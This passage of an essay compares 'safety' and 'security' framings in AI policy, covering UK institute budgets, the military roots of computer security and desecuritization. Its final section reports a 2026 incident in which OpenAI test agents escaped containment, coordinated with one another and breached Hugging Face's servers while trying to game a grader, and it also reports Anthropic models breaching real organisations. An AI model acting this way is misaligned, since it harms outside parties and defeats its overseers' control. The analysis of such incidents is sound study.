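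The extra £120 million came 20 months after the name change. If ministers spread it over the last three years of the plan, the institute would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. Supporters of the word "security" could say that it had finally helped to win money. An institute with "security" in its name fits easily into the budget's package of security spending. The chancellor, John Healey, called national security the first duty of any government when he presented the budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, listed the institute's money under "AI security", together with £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects.

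But other things had changed by then. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Days before the budget, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as The Straits Times reported. Britain had a new prime minister, and techUK had asked for more money for the institute. The same budget gave £23 million to an AI Economics Institute and £140 million to support British AI companies, so the government was also paying for AI work that it didn't call security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies even the security spending on economic grounds, arguing that businesses would adopt AI only if the country could withstand the risks.

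Institutes that kept "safety" in their names have much smaller budgets than the British one. In 2024 Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, and in 2025 Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own. Canada's institute gets C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's funding. The British name can't explain this gap, which already existed when both were called safety institutes. Britain had decided in 2023 to be a world leader in testing AI, while Canada had put far more of its new AI money into computing power than into its institute.

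The British figures rule out a large, immediate gain from the word "security", but a slower gain is still possible, and ministers might have cut the institute's funding more deeply if it had kept its old name.

### Who may apply for a grant

A label can also affect where money goes by determining which research is eligible. In 2023 the NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme worth up to $20 million that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy helped fund. The programme covered research on systems that would stay safe in conditions their designers hadn't foreseen, but excluded research on defending them against adversaries.

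Researchers who wanted to protect AI from deception could turn to the Defense Department. Its research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) from about 2020 to 2024. DARPA chose Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to lead one of the programme's projects. One danger they studied was that someone might put stickers on a stop sign to make a self-driving car misread it.

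A team that wants cars to recognise damaged stop signs can apply to the NSF's safety programme if it studies signs that have faded or rusted, but it has to look elsewhere for funding if it studies signs that a vandal has altered. Both projects might use the same cameras, the same kind of model and many of the same training methods, so the team might be tempted to describe its work differently to each funder. A team that thought the two problems belonged together would have trouble finding a single grant for both.

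A sensible funder may still want to separate them, because reviewers who understand rare weather may not understand attackers, and a small programme can't cover everything. The NSF also funded research on attacks under its cybersecurity programme, including nearly $10 million from 2018 for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. So the exclusion sent researchers to other reviewers and budgets, but they could still apply for public money to study attacks.

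The names of these programmes were a poor guide to what they would fund. GARD's full title contains neither "safety" nor "security". The British Challenge Fund had "security" in its publicity but accepted work on protecting critical systems from failure as well as on misuse. Eligibility depended on the written rules, and officials can write almost any rules for a programme whether they call it "safety" or "security".

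### Presenting catastrophic risk as a national-security matter

Some AI researchers want to go further and persuade governments that the most advanced AI is a matter of national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to surpass people within years and to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up couldn't protect such a system from foreign spies, and that only a government had the authority, vetted staff and secure buildings to do so. He expected the US government to start a project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

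*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses a similar frame. Dan Hendrycks, whose 2021 research agenda had made defending against attackers part of machine learning safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons and proposes similar policies. States would deter one another from trying to dominate through AI, and would keep dangerous systems from terrorists. The comparison is useful for persuading officials, who already understand deterrence and export controls and have colleagues who work on them, even if they have never heard of reward hacking.

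Critics worry that convincing officials AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic also gives them a reason to want it first. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race could lead developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing yet. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, as advocates assume, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it was finished. The hurry to build it would also make people more likely to lose control of it.

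Advocates can answer that officials will notice the military value of AI whatever words researchers use, and that people who understand the dangers should take part in the discussions. People can also argue for restraint while talking about national security. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, opposed a secret crash programme because rivals would see it as a threat. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. But that same month, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people.

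The disagreement is about whether a speaker can convince officials that AI is dangerous without also convincing them that it is worth pursuing. Those two events from 2024 suggest that both can happen, but neither shows what the officials would have done if researchers had spoken only of safety.

Campaigners have also presented climate change as a security issue, and there is some experimental evidence on how people respond. Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012) showed Americans news articles that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful, while the national security article seemed to anger some of those who already doubted climate change. Officials might respond differently to AI, since these readers were members of the public reacting to a familiar and divisive issue. Still, the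 result is a reason not to assume that "security" persuades everyone.

### How to find out

The most direct test would be an experiment in which officials and legislators' staff read descriptions of an AI institute that differ only in its name. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to read about an "AI Safety Institute" and the other half about an "AI Security Institute", with the same tasks, staff and cost. Each participant would say whether to fund it, how much to give it and which department should run it. If about half would fund the safety version, a trial with 400 participants would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more people. This design would isolate the effect of the word, but people spend hypothetical money more freely than real money.

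Researchers could check this by comparing the budgets of bodies that switched from "safety" to "security" with those of similar bodies that kept "safety", over several years before and after the change. Suppose the renamed bodies' budgets grew by 50% and the others' by 40%. Only the difference of 10 percentage points could be due to the name, and even that might have another cause, because governments choose which bodies to rename. A ministry that already planned to spend more on fighting crime might adopt the new name for that reason.

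The comparison would need dozens of bodies, and AI so far has only one clear case of a change from "safety" to "security". Researchers could add agencies in other fields, such as food, transport and nuclear power, but would have to exclude any that changed their work and their name together. The British institute might not qualify, because the government dropped bias from the institute's remit on the day it announced the new name.

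## Does the word "security" bring the military with it?

The claim that "security" brings the military with it may mean that the word sounds military, that the armed forces created the field, or that an institution behaves differently once it adopts the word. We can test the first by asking people how the word sounds to them, and the second by checking archives to see who paid for early research. Testing the third requires comparing an institution's work before and after it adopted the word.

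### How the word sounds

Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, write that national security dominates public debate so much that people often take "security" to mean national security. They support this with quotations, including one from a 2001 magazine article that imagined Chinese hackers disrupting the New York Stock Exchange and opening the spillway of the Grand Coulee Dam. The quotations show how some politicians and journalists talked about computers, but not what their audiences understood. The researchers had also interviewed 72 web users about the dangers they saw online, but were still analysing the answers at the time.

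Some of the military connotation may come from the prefix "cyber". *Cybersecurity*, a survey article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, quotes the researchers Wagner and Vieth, who thought "cyber" was becoming a metaphor for threats and "the necessary militarisation". It also quotes the legal scholar Andrea Matwyshyn, who calls "cybersecurity" Washington's new name for what people in Silicon Valley had called "infosec" or simply "security". If she is right, engineers used "security" for years without meaning anything military by it.

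Whether "security" brings the military to mind probably also depends on the words around it. Few people think of soldiers when they hear "job security", but many may when they hear "homeland security". For "AI security" we have little more than individual reactions. Kaba associates "security" with the armed state, while the TechRadar journalist who covered the British institute's new name took the word to mean cybersecurity. The proposed experiment with two names for the same institute could also test for a military association, because participants would say which department should run the institute.

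### Secret files on shared computers

The evidence about origins is much better. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the US military's interest in computer security to the 1960s, when several people began sharing one computer at the same time. Earlier machines ran one program at a time, so an organisation with secrets could lock the computer in a vault. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could serve 24 people at once, each at a separate terminal. The Defense Department paid for much of this research and wanted to use the results.

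Universities had to stop one person's program from overwriting another's, but didn't worry much about people reading each other's files. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, told a computer conference that this wasn't enough. He said that programs "must be considered to be hostile" and that a system had to prevent unauthorised reading as well as writing. Unauthorised reading mattered more to the military than to universities, because a spy only has to read a war plan to succeed, while a student who reads a classmate's data may do no damage.

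That October the Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, with members from the NSA, the CIA, defence contractors and universities. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), the task force's report, was about protecting classified information on shared computers. It proposed labelling users, terminals and files the way the military already labelled paper documents, as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Officials kept the report itself classified as confidential until 1975, which kept its advice from many people who could have used it. Ware wrote in 1979 that civilian agencies and industry had generally had no access to it.

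In the early 1970s the Air Force paid for work to turn such rules into mathematics. The best-known result was the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Give each level of secrecy a number, from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret. If a user has clearance *u* and a file has level *f*, the user may

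read the file only if *u* ≥ *f*, and write to it only if *u* ≤ *f*.

The reading rule keeps a person with secret clearance out of top-secret files. The writing rule stops a program that handles top-secret data from copying the data into an unclassified file, where anybody could read it. The writing rule is needed because someone might have hidden a spying function in a program that a trusted officer runs.

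Together the rules stop secrets from flowing downwards, but they do little to keep false information out of files. A user with no clearance has *u* = 0, which satisfies the writing rule for every file, so the model would let that user add a false report to a top-secret file. This would leak no secret, but a general might act on the false report. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, but most of the military's effort still went into confidentiality.

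Engineers tried to stop leaks that a bank would probably have ignored. Suppose a hidden program with top-secret access is passing information to an ordinary user. It can open a shared unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave the file closed to signal a 0. The system prevents anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it, so the ordinary user can detect each signal by trying to write to the file. At ten signals a second, a 56-bit encryption key would leak in under six seconds. Designers found they couldn't remove all such "covert channels" from a shared computer, so they settled for making them slow.

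### The Orange Book and its customers

In 1983 the Defense Department published its criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. In the revised edition, the Department of Defense (1985) told manufacturers that it placed "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". Ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. To get a B, a system had to label data by sensitivity and enforce rules based on those labels. To get an A1, the manufacturer also had to use formal methods to show that the system's specification matched its security model. A system without labels could not get above a C, even if it had excellent protection against embezzlement.

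Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, replied that businesses worried mainly about integrity. A company can survive a competitor learning what it paid for paper, but it can't survive a clerk who can invent suppliers and pay them. Defence specialists took the criticism seriously. The NSA's computer security centre helped sponsor a meeting that experts held in response that October, described in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Four years later, the National Research Council still found the Orange Book weak on integrity.

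The NSA also fought to keep control of the field. In 1980 Stephen Walker, the Defense Department official in charge of computer security policy, proposed putting a national centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. As Walker later recalled, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." Inman then offered to house the centre at the NSA, which he had already arranged with Walker's superior. The centre opened there in 1981. Congress partly reversed this in 1987 by making the civilian bureau responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers.

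Customers limited the military's influence more than Congress did. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the first system to earn an A1 rating. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a rival product, then cancelled it because too few people would buy it. Steven Lipner, the manager who cancelled it, concludes in his history of the criteria, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), that both the rating scheme and the security model behind it largely fell out of use. By the 1990s the armed forces were buying ordinary commercial software such as Windows NT.

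The military paid for much of the early security research and pushed it towards secrecy. But this is a poor reason to prefer the word "safety", because safety engineering also has military roots. Fault trees, for example, were first used on Minuteman missiles.

### Nissenbaum's two conceptions

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, asked whom computer security is supposed to protect. She and her colleagues were trying to design a web browser that respected its users' values, and found that experts gave two incompatible answers.

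In what the researchers call the ordinary conception, security protects the people who use computers. Users don't want anyone to damage their files, enter their machines without permission or read their letters. The values at stake include property, privacy, autonomy and anonymity. The researchers describe the purpose of this kind of security as "safety", a word many activists use in a similar way.

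In the national-security conception, security means protecting the state or society as a whole from dangers grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Nissenbaum's later paper, *Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (2005), traces this view to owners of intellectual property as well as government agencies. The 2001 paper gives the example of a Senate committee that had approved raising the budget of the FBI's computer crime units from $4 million to $10 million, to fight hacking and "digital piracy". Film and music companies could thus benefit from arguments about the nation's security without the armed forces being involved.

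The two conceptions also favour different methods. People in a dangerous neighbourhood can make themselves less vulnerable with metal doors and better locks, or they can weaken the threat by constantly watching the streets and searching anyone who looks suspicious. Either might reduce burglary. Locks may cost more, but they impose little on other people, while surveillance intrudes on everyone who uses the street.

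If a team designing a messaging app works for the user, it lists everyone who might read her messages, such as a thief, a violent husband, a dishonest employee of the company, or the police of a country she has criticised. End-to-end encryption protects the messages from all of them while they travel between phones. If the team works for the state, it lists people who might use the app to plan an attack, and encryption protects their messages too. The team might then keep a spare key to every conversation and hand it over when a judge signs a warrant. The second team considers the spare key necessary for security and the first considers it a flaw, so no amount of engineering skill will make the app satisfy both.

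The US government tried to build something like this in 1993. Its Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of the key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could defeat the scheme. The chip checked that a call included the data investigators would need to find the key, but it checked using a number with only 65,536 possible values. A user could try false data until some passed, then make an encrypted call that investigators couldn't decrypt. The public didn't want the chip, and the government gave up on it.

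Even officials concerned with national security sometimes favor encryption over government access to communications. In 2024 the US government disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, federal officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps. The government had required the wiretap systems for its own investigators, but they created a weakness that a foreign state could use. Protecting individuals' messages therefore also helped protect the country.

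Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the anonymity technique behind the Tor network in the 1990s so that intelligence officers could use the internet without revealing who they were. If only the navy had used the network, anybody who saw a connection from it would have known that the user worked for the navy, so the developers opened it to the public to hide the officers among other users. Activists now rely on this military invention to avoid surveillance, including surveillance by the NSA, which has tried to identify Tor's users.

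Nissenbaum and colleagues concluded that browser designers had to choose one conception, and chose the user's. Their distinction is more useful than asking whether a technology has military or civilian origins, but we can't apply it from the word alone. In 2019, for example, ministers spoke of "user safety" when they asked Facebook not to extend its encryption.

### What critics feared at the British institute

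On the day Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, AI Now published a statement in which its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), objected to the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She took it as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of the most advanced models. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would examine the systems superficially and then declare them fit for use. She wanted the kind of independent evaluation that engineers apply to safety-critical equipment, insulated from partnerships with industry.

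Khlaaf raised national security concerns of her own. She warned that commercial models have flaws that hackers can exploit, and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. A military that rushed to adopt these models could therefore make the country less secure.

She had made a longer version of this argument in October 2024 with Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-director, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal. Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, criticises the attention policymakers gave to whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The three thought it more pressing that armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Commercial models learn from huge collections of text that include personal data, and an army could use that data to track people. An enemy could also plant misleading text on the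 web for a model to learn from, and any military system later built on that model would inherit the weakness. They concluded that governments might need to keep military systems separate from commercial models altogether.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies and some AI safety organisations of deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft set risk thresholds over decades, but nobody has agreed on any for AI. According to the paper, these groups argue that delay is the greatest risk because a rival power may get dangerous AI first, and they use this to justify giving unproven systems to the armed forces. But if those systems are easy to attack or often wrong, rushing to deploy them creates the danger it was meant to prevent.

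Small error rates can have grave results in targeting. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, cited intelligence sources who said an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong about 10% of the time. If both figures are right, it marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military disputed the account and said it did not use AI to identify militants. Lavender was not a commercial chatbot, so the case shows what is at stake in setting a threshold but is not evidence of how commercial models perform.

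These arguments give good reasons to test military AI strictly, but they are weak evidence that the word "security" causes the problem. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticise people who say "safety". Their term "safety revisionism" refers to the loose borrowing from safety engineering that Khlaaf criticised in 2023. Companies' decisions about military use don't depend on which word they use either. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons ten days before the British institute changed its name. Both companies still had safety teams and published safety policies.

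The institute's links to the security services are also older than its present name. In September 2023 the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute announced an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The American institute also formed its taskforce with the Defense Department while it still had "safety" in its name. The partnership with the defence laboratory came with the new British name, so both may have happened because ministers wanted the institute to do more work on national security. To show that the word itself had an effect, we would need to find decisions that changed because of it, such as an official's refusal to publish a result because a "security" institute ought to keep it secret.

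### Safety rules in the armed forces

Military rules for preventing accidents are often strict, though critics sometimes assume that military control means lower standards of safety. The US military has had a standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, since 1969. Engineers list the hazards of a new aircraft or weapon and rate each one by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it, so a project manager can't sign off on a fault that might well kill the crew.

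Khlaaf and Myers West think this supports their view that the armed forces should hold AI to existing military standards. But the standard covers only *unintentional* death, injury and damage. A missile can pass if it never explodes in storage and always hits its target, whoever the target is. The standard protects soldiers and bystanders from accidents, but it doesn't address whether anyone should fire the missile.

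Strict rules can also fail in practice. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor and the Ministry of Defence had produced the aircraft's safety case. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The government then set up a separate Military Aviation Authority. A chatbot might not get a safety case at all. If officials buy it as office software and staff later use it to plan operations, nobody may have assessed it as part of a weapon system.

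### Security specialists who distrust the state

Many people who work in security regard governments as adversaries. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab have found Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and activists. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus to governments. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for attacking about 1,400 of its users, and an American court found NSO liable in 2024. The specialists who gathered the evidence call their work "security" and use the same methods as those who protect armies.

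George Jelen, an NSA officer, noticed this distrust early. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote him writing in 1985 that for many people "the enemy most to be feared is government itself". He contrasted computer security, which developed around the time of the Watergate scandal, with the older field of code-making, which matured during the Second World War, when Americans trusted the government more.

Specialists can disagree sharply about the threat of cyberwar, and those who take it seriously don't all come from the military or intelligence agencies. In a 2010 public debate described by the political science site Good Authority, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg argued that the government had exaggerated the threat, and that the NSA's efforts to control the internet were the greater danger. Mike McConnell, the former NSA director, defended the warnings.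 His debate partner was Jonathan Zittrain, a left-leaning law professor who thought the internet was fragile.

Civilian agencies do some of the most important security work. The National Bureau of Standards, which Walker had wanted to run the computer security centre, is now NIST. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard. It then published the 15 designs it accepted, asked everyone to try to break them, and chose a design by two Belgians. That design is now standard in banking and web browsing, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for top-secret information.

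But a civilian agency isn't necessarily independent. In 2006 NIST also approved a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. In 2013 journalists reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the method, and NIST withdrew it the next year. Because the standard was published, outsiders could at least examine it, and two Microsoft researchers had pointed out in 2007 that the method might contain a back door.

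### Desecuritization and the loss of urgency

Some scholars want governments to give civilians the leading role in cybersecurity. *Desecuritising cybersecurity* (Burton and Lain, 2020) calls for desecuritization, in which a political community stops treating an issue as a threat to its survival and relies less on exceptional measures. The military would still handle military threats. A NATO-backed centre supported the research at an early stage, so even a defence organisation may fund arguments against military control.

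Burton and Lain cite the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world and demanded payment. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The software exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had discovered and kept secret for its own use, until somebody stole and published the agency's tools. Burton and Lain write that Microsoft could have released a fix if the NSA had told it about the flaw. Microsoft did release one for its current systems two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time. A private researcher, not an intelligence agency, found the switch that stopped the software from spreading.

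The simplest way to desecuritize an issue is never to describe it as a security issue, but it is too late for that in computing. Officials can still use calmer language and report the damage an attack has done instead of the disaster it might have caused. Governments can also try to avoid what political scientists call a security dilemma. A country may break into a rival's network just to get early warning of an attack, but the rival can't tell this from preparation for one and may respond in kind. Reporting flaws to manufacturers and strengthening basic defences are less likely to alarm anyone.

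Finally, governments can return the issue to ordinary politics and plan for failures they can't prevent. Paper ballots let an election continue if a hacker or a power cut disables the voting machines. Burton and Lain want police, local government, companies and civil society to do more of this work. They doubt that military and intelligence officials would lead the change, because many of them gain money and influence from the threat. They also admit that companies have been reluctant to pay, and that society may be too poorly coordinated to replace the agencies that now respond.

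Treating a danger as ordinary business rather than a security threat may slow the response. A minister who convinces parliament that the country's survival is at stake can get money, staff and new powers in days. One who presents the same problem as ordinary business has to compete with hospitals and schools for funding, consult the people affected and defend the plan in committee. The delay is a serious drawback if the danger is growing quickly, though it also gives critics time to discover that the threat is exaggerated or the remedy harmful.

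Civilians can act quickly if they already have the legal power. On the night of 13 December 2020, after hackers had tampered with network software made by SolarWinds, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software by noon the next day. Years earlier, Congress had debated and passed the law that allowed such orders, so nobody had to suspend the usual rules.

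Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable power, but Parliament could give it one through ordinary legislation, with limits and a right of appeal. People who believe AI could threaten human survival could support this without toning down their warnings, because a civilian regulator can act on a grave danger under published rules. But if the danger arose before Parliament passed the law, ministers would have to rely on the companies' cooperation or ask for emergency powers.

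## Does intent still separate the two when an AI system does the attacking?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. This was a security breach, but no person had ordered an attack. The usual rule uses intent to assign accidents to safety and attacks to security, and here it is unclear whose intent should count.

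### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", from a target program. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some tasks may have no solution.

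Agents stuck on these tasks exploited flaws in OpenAI's own systems to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

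The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right flags by cheating. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the flags. They searched Hugging Face for information that might help them fool the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags straight away.

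The evidence about the agents' aim has limits. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they warned that the model, which was also behind about 5% of the attacking agents, might have described them too charitably. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both accounts trace the attack to the test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

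### Whose intention counts?

If we ask what the people at OpenAI intended, the attack was an accident. They wanted to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, and the environment failed to contain the agents.

The agents' behaviour looks much more like an attack. They chose a target, searched for ways in and tried something else when one approach failed. A mechanical fault, such as a worn valve, doesn't adapt in this way. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. A few agents refused to take part.

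A model writes this reasoning before it acts, and the text may leave out some of what shaped the action. We can still use it as evidence of what the agents were working towards, without deciding whether a model has intentions as a person does.

Intent is hard to apply here partly because it can mean intending to break in or intending to do harm. Suppose a student breaks into a school office to find out how the teachers will mark an exam, but doesn't intend to hurt anyone. The school would still call this a security problem, because its locks have to stop intruders whatever their motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face resembled this student. Their attack was a security problem if that only requires a purposeful intrusion. If it requires malice, neither the attack nor the student's break-in was one. The SEMA grid has columns for accidental and malicious causes, and neither case obviously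 fits in them.

The direction of the harm gives a clearer answer. The incident was a safety problem for OpenAI, whose system harmed outsiders, and a security problem for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed from outside. But the agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, so OpenAI's models harmed OpenAI too.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the event an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This is a fair description if "accidental" refers to what the people did and "attack" to what the agents did.

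### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

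A configuration mistake is closer to an ordinary accident, because people set up a test wrongly and can make a repeat less likely by setting it up correctly. OpenAI had made mistakes too, but its agents got out by exploiting flaws that nobody there knew about.

What a model could tell about its target also matters. A model that took a real company's computer for part of the exercise would be attacking the company by mistake, but many of OpenAI's agents had noted that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. The difference would matter little to the owners of the 15 systems, who had to find and remove malicious software as they would after a criminal attack.

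### What each organisation called it

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "intrusion" by an autonomous AI agent system. The company also reported the incident to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and also called it a "security incident". But in the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed that no company could solve "AI safety" by working in secret.

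The Cloud Security Alliance, an association that promotes secure cloud computing, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for company security chiefs. The post-mortem classes the event as an AI security incident while stating that "No human directed the attack."

| Organisation | Its words for the event | Who worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | "Security incident", "intrusion" | Its security team and outside forensic experts |
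| OpenAI | "Security incident" in July; also "misaligned behavior" in August | Security staff, alignment researchers, lawyers and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike |
| METR and Redwood Research | "Hacking incident", "misalignment incident" | Three researchers who studied the agents' behaviour |
| Cloud Security Alliance | "AI security incident" | Company security chiefs, who reviewed the post-mortem |

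By late August OpenAI was treating the incident as both a safety problem and a security problem. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security.

The two groups of specialists recommend different fixes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security practitioners, finds the agents' methods new only in their speed and autonomy. It recommends familiar measures, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and using short-lived credentials. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt that better security controls alone can prevent a repeat.

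OpenAI has evidence that changing how it runs a model can also help. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, 700 would become about 7. They could still do serious damage if they found a way out and told others, so OpenAI would also need strong containment.

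### Qi and colleagues' four comparisons

In a framework published two years before the attack, Qi and colleagues compare safety and security by what people want to protect, whom or what they protect it from, how they frame the problem, and how law and government handle it. Qi and colleagues present these as typical differences and don't expect every case to fall on one side.

Under the heading of protection, Qi and colleagues count "uncontrolled rogue AIs" among safety concerns. OpenAI's part in the attack fits this description, while protecting Hugging Face's servers and data is a matter of security. They often describe a security failure that leads to a safety failure, as when a hacker makes a system dangerous to its users. At OpenAI, the models' misbehaviour came first and then led to security breaches at two companies.

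Comparing the threats is less conclusive. OpenAI's agents adapted to obstacles as an adversary would, but they worked inside the company and no hostile person controlled them. The people in Qi and colleagues' borderline case, who provoke a chatbot for fun, are not much like these agents.

Qi and colleagues also put the contrast between likely accidents and worst cases into mathematical terms. Let *L*(*d*, *x*) be the loss when a system with design *d* meets situation *x*. A safety team chooses *d* to make

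the average of *L*(*d*, *x*) over the situations it expects

as small as possible. A security team instead tries to reduce

the largest *L*(*d*, *x*) that an attacker can bring about.

OpenAI's tests show how an average can mislead even without an outside attacker. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would find a way out by itself, and that a company runs 20,000 agents. We would expect two escapes, and the chance of at least one is

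1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or about 86%. If the agents are truly isolated, the other 19,998 do no harm. But if they can share what they learn, a single escape may be enough for hundreds of them. Of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in. The company therefore had to plan for the most dangerous agent, as a security team would.

Qi and colleagues warn that safety rules don't always lead companies to think about attackers. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance on cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made cybersecurity a legal requirement. AI developers have similarly overlooked security. In one technical report on a large language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of the word "safety" and only five of "security."

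Liability may also depend on who caused the harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company could be liable if its model did damage and it had installed no safeguards. If the company had followed best practice and a user then defeated the safeguards, a court might decide that the user had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. OpenAI would struggle to make this argument because it had reduced the safeguards itself and no outside user was involved.

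The main US law against hacking punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission, so a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended to do so. Hugging Face could have suffered a real break-in even if no one committed this crime.

The framework helps a company decide which experts to call, even though it doesn't give the incident a single label. OpenAI needed alignment researchers to find out why its agents ignored the limits of their task, and security engineers to find out how the agents got past the barriers. The framework doesn't settle who should be in charge if the two groups disagree, for example about when to restart the tests.

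### Keeping intent as the boundary

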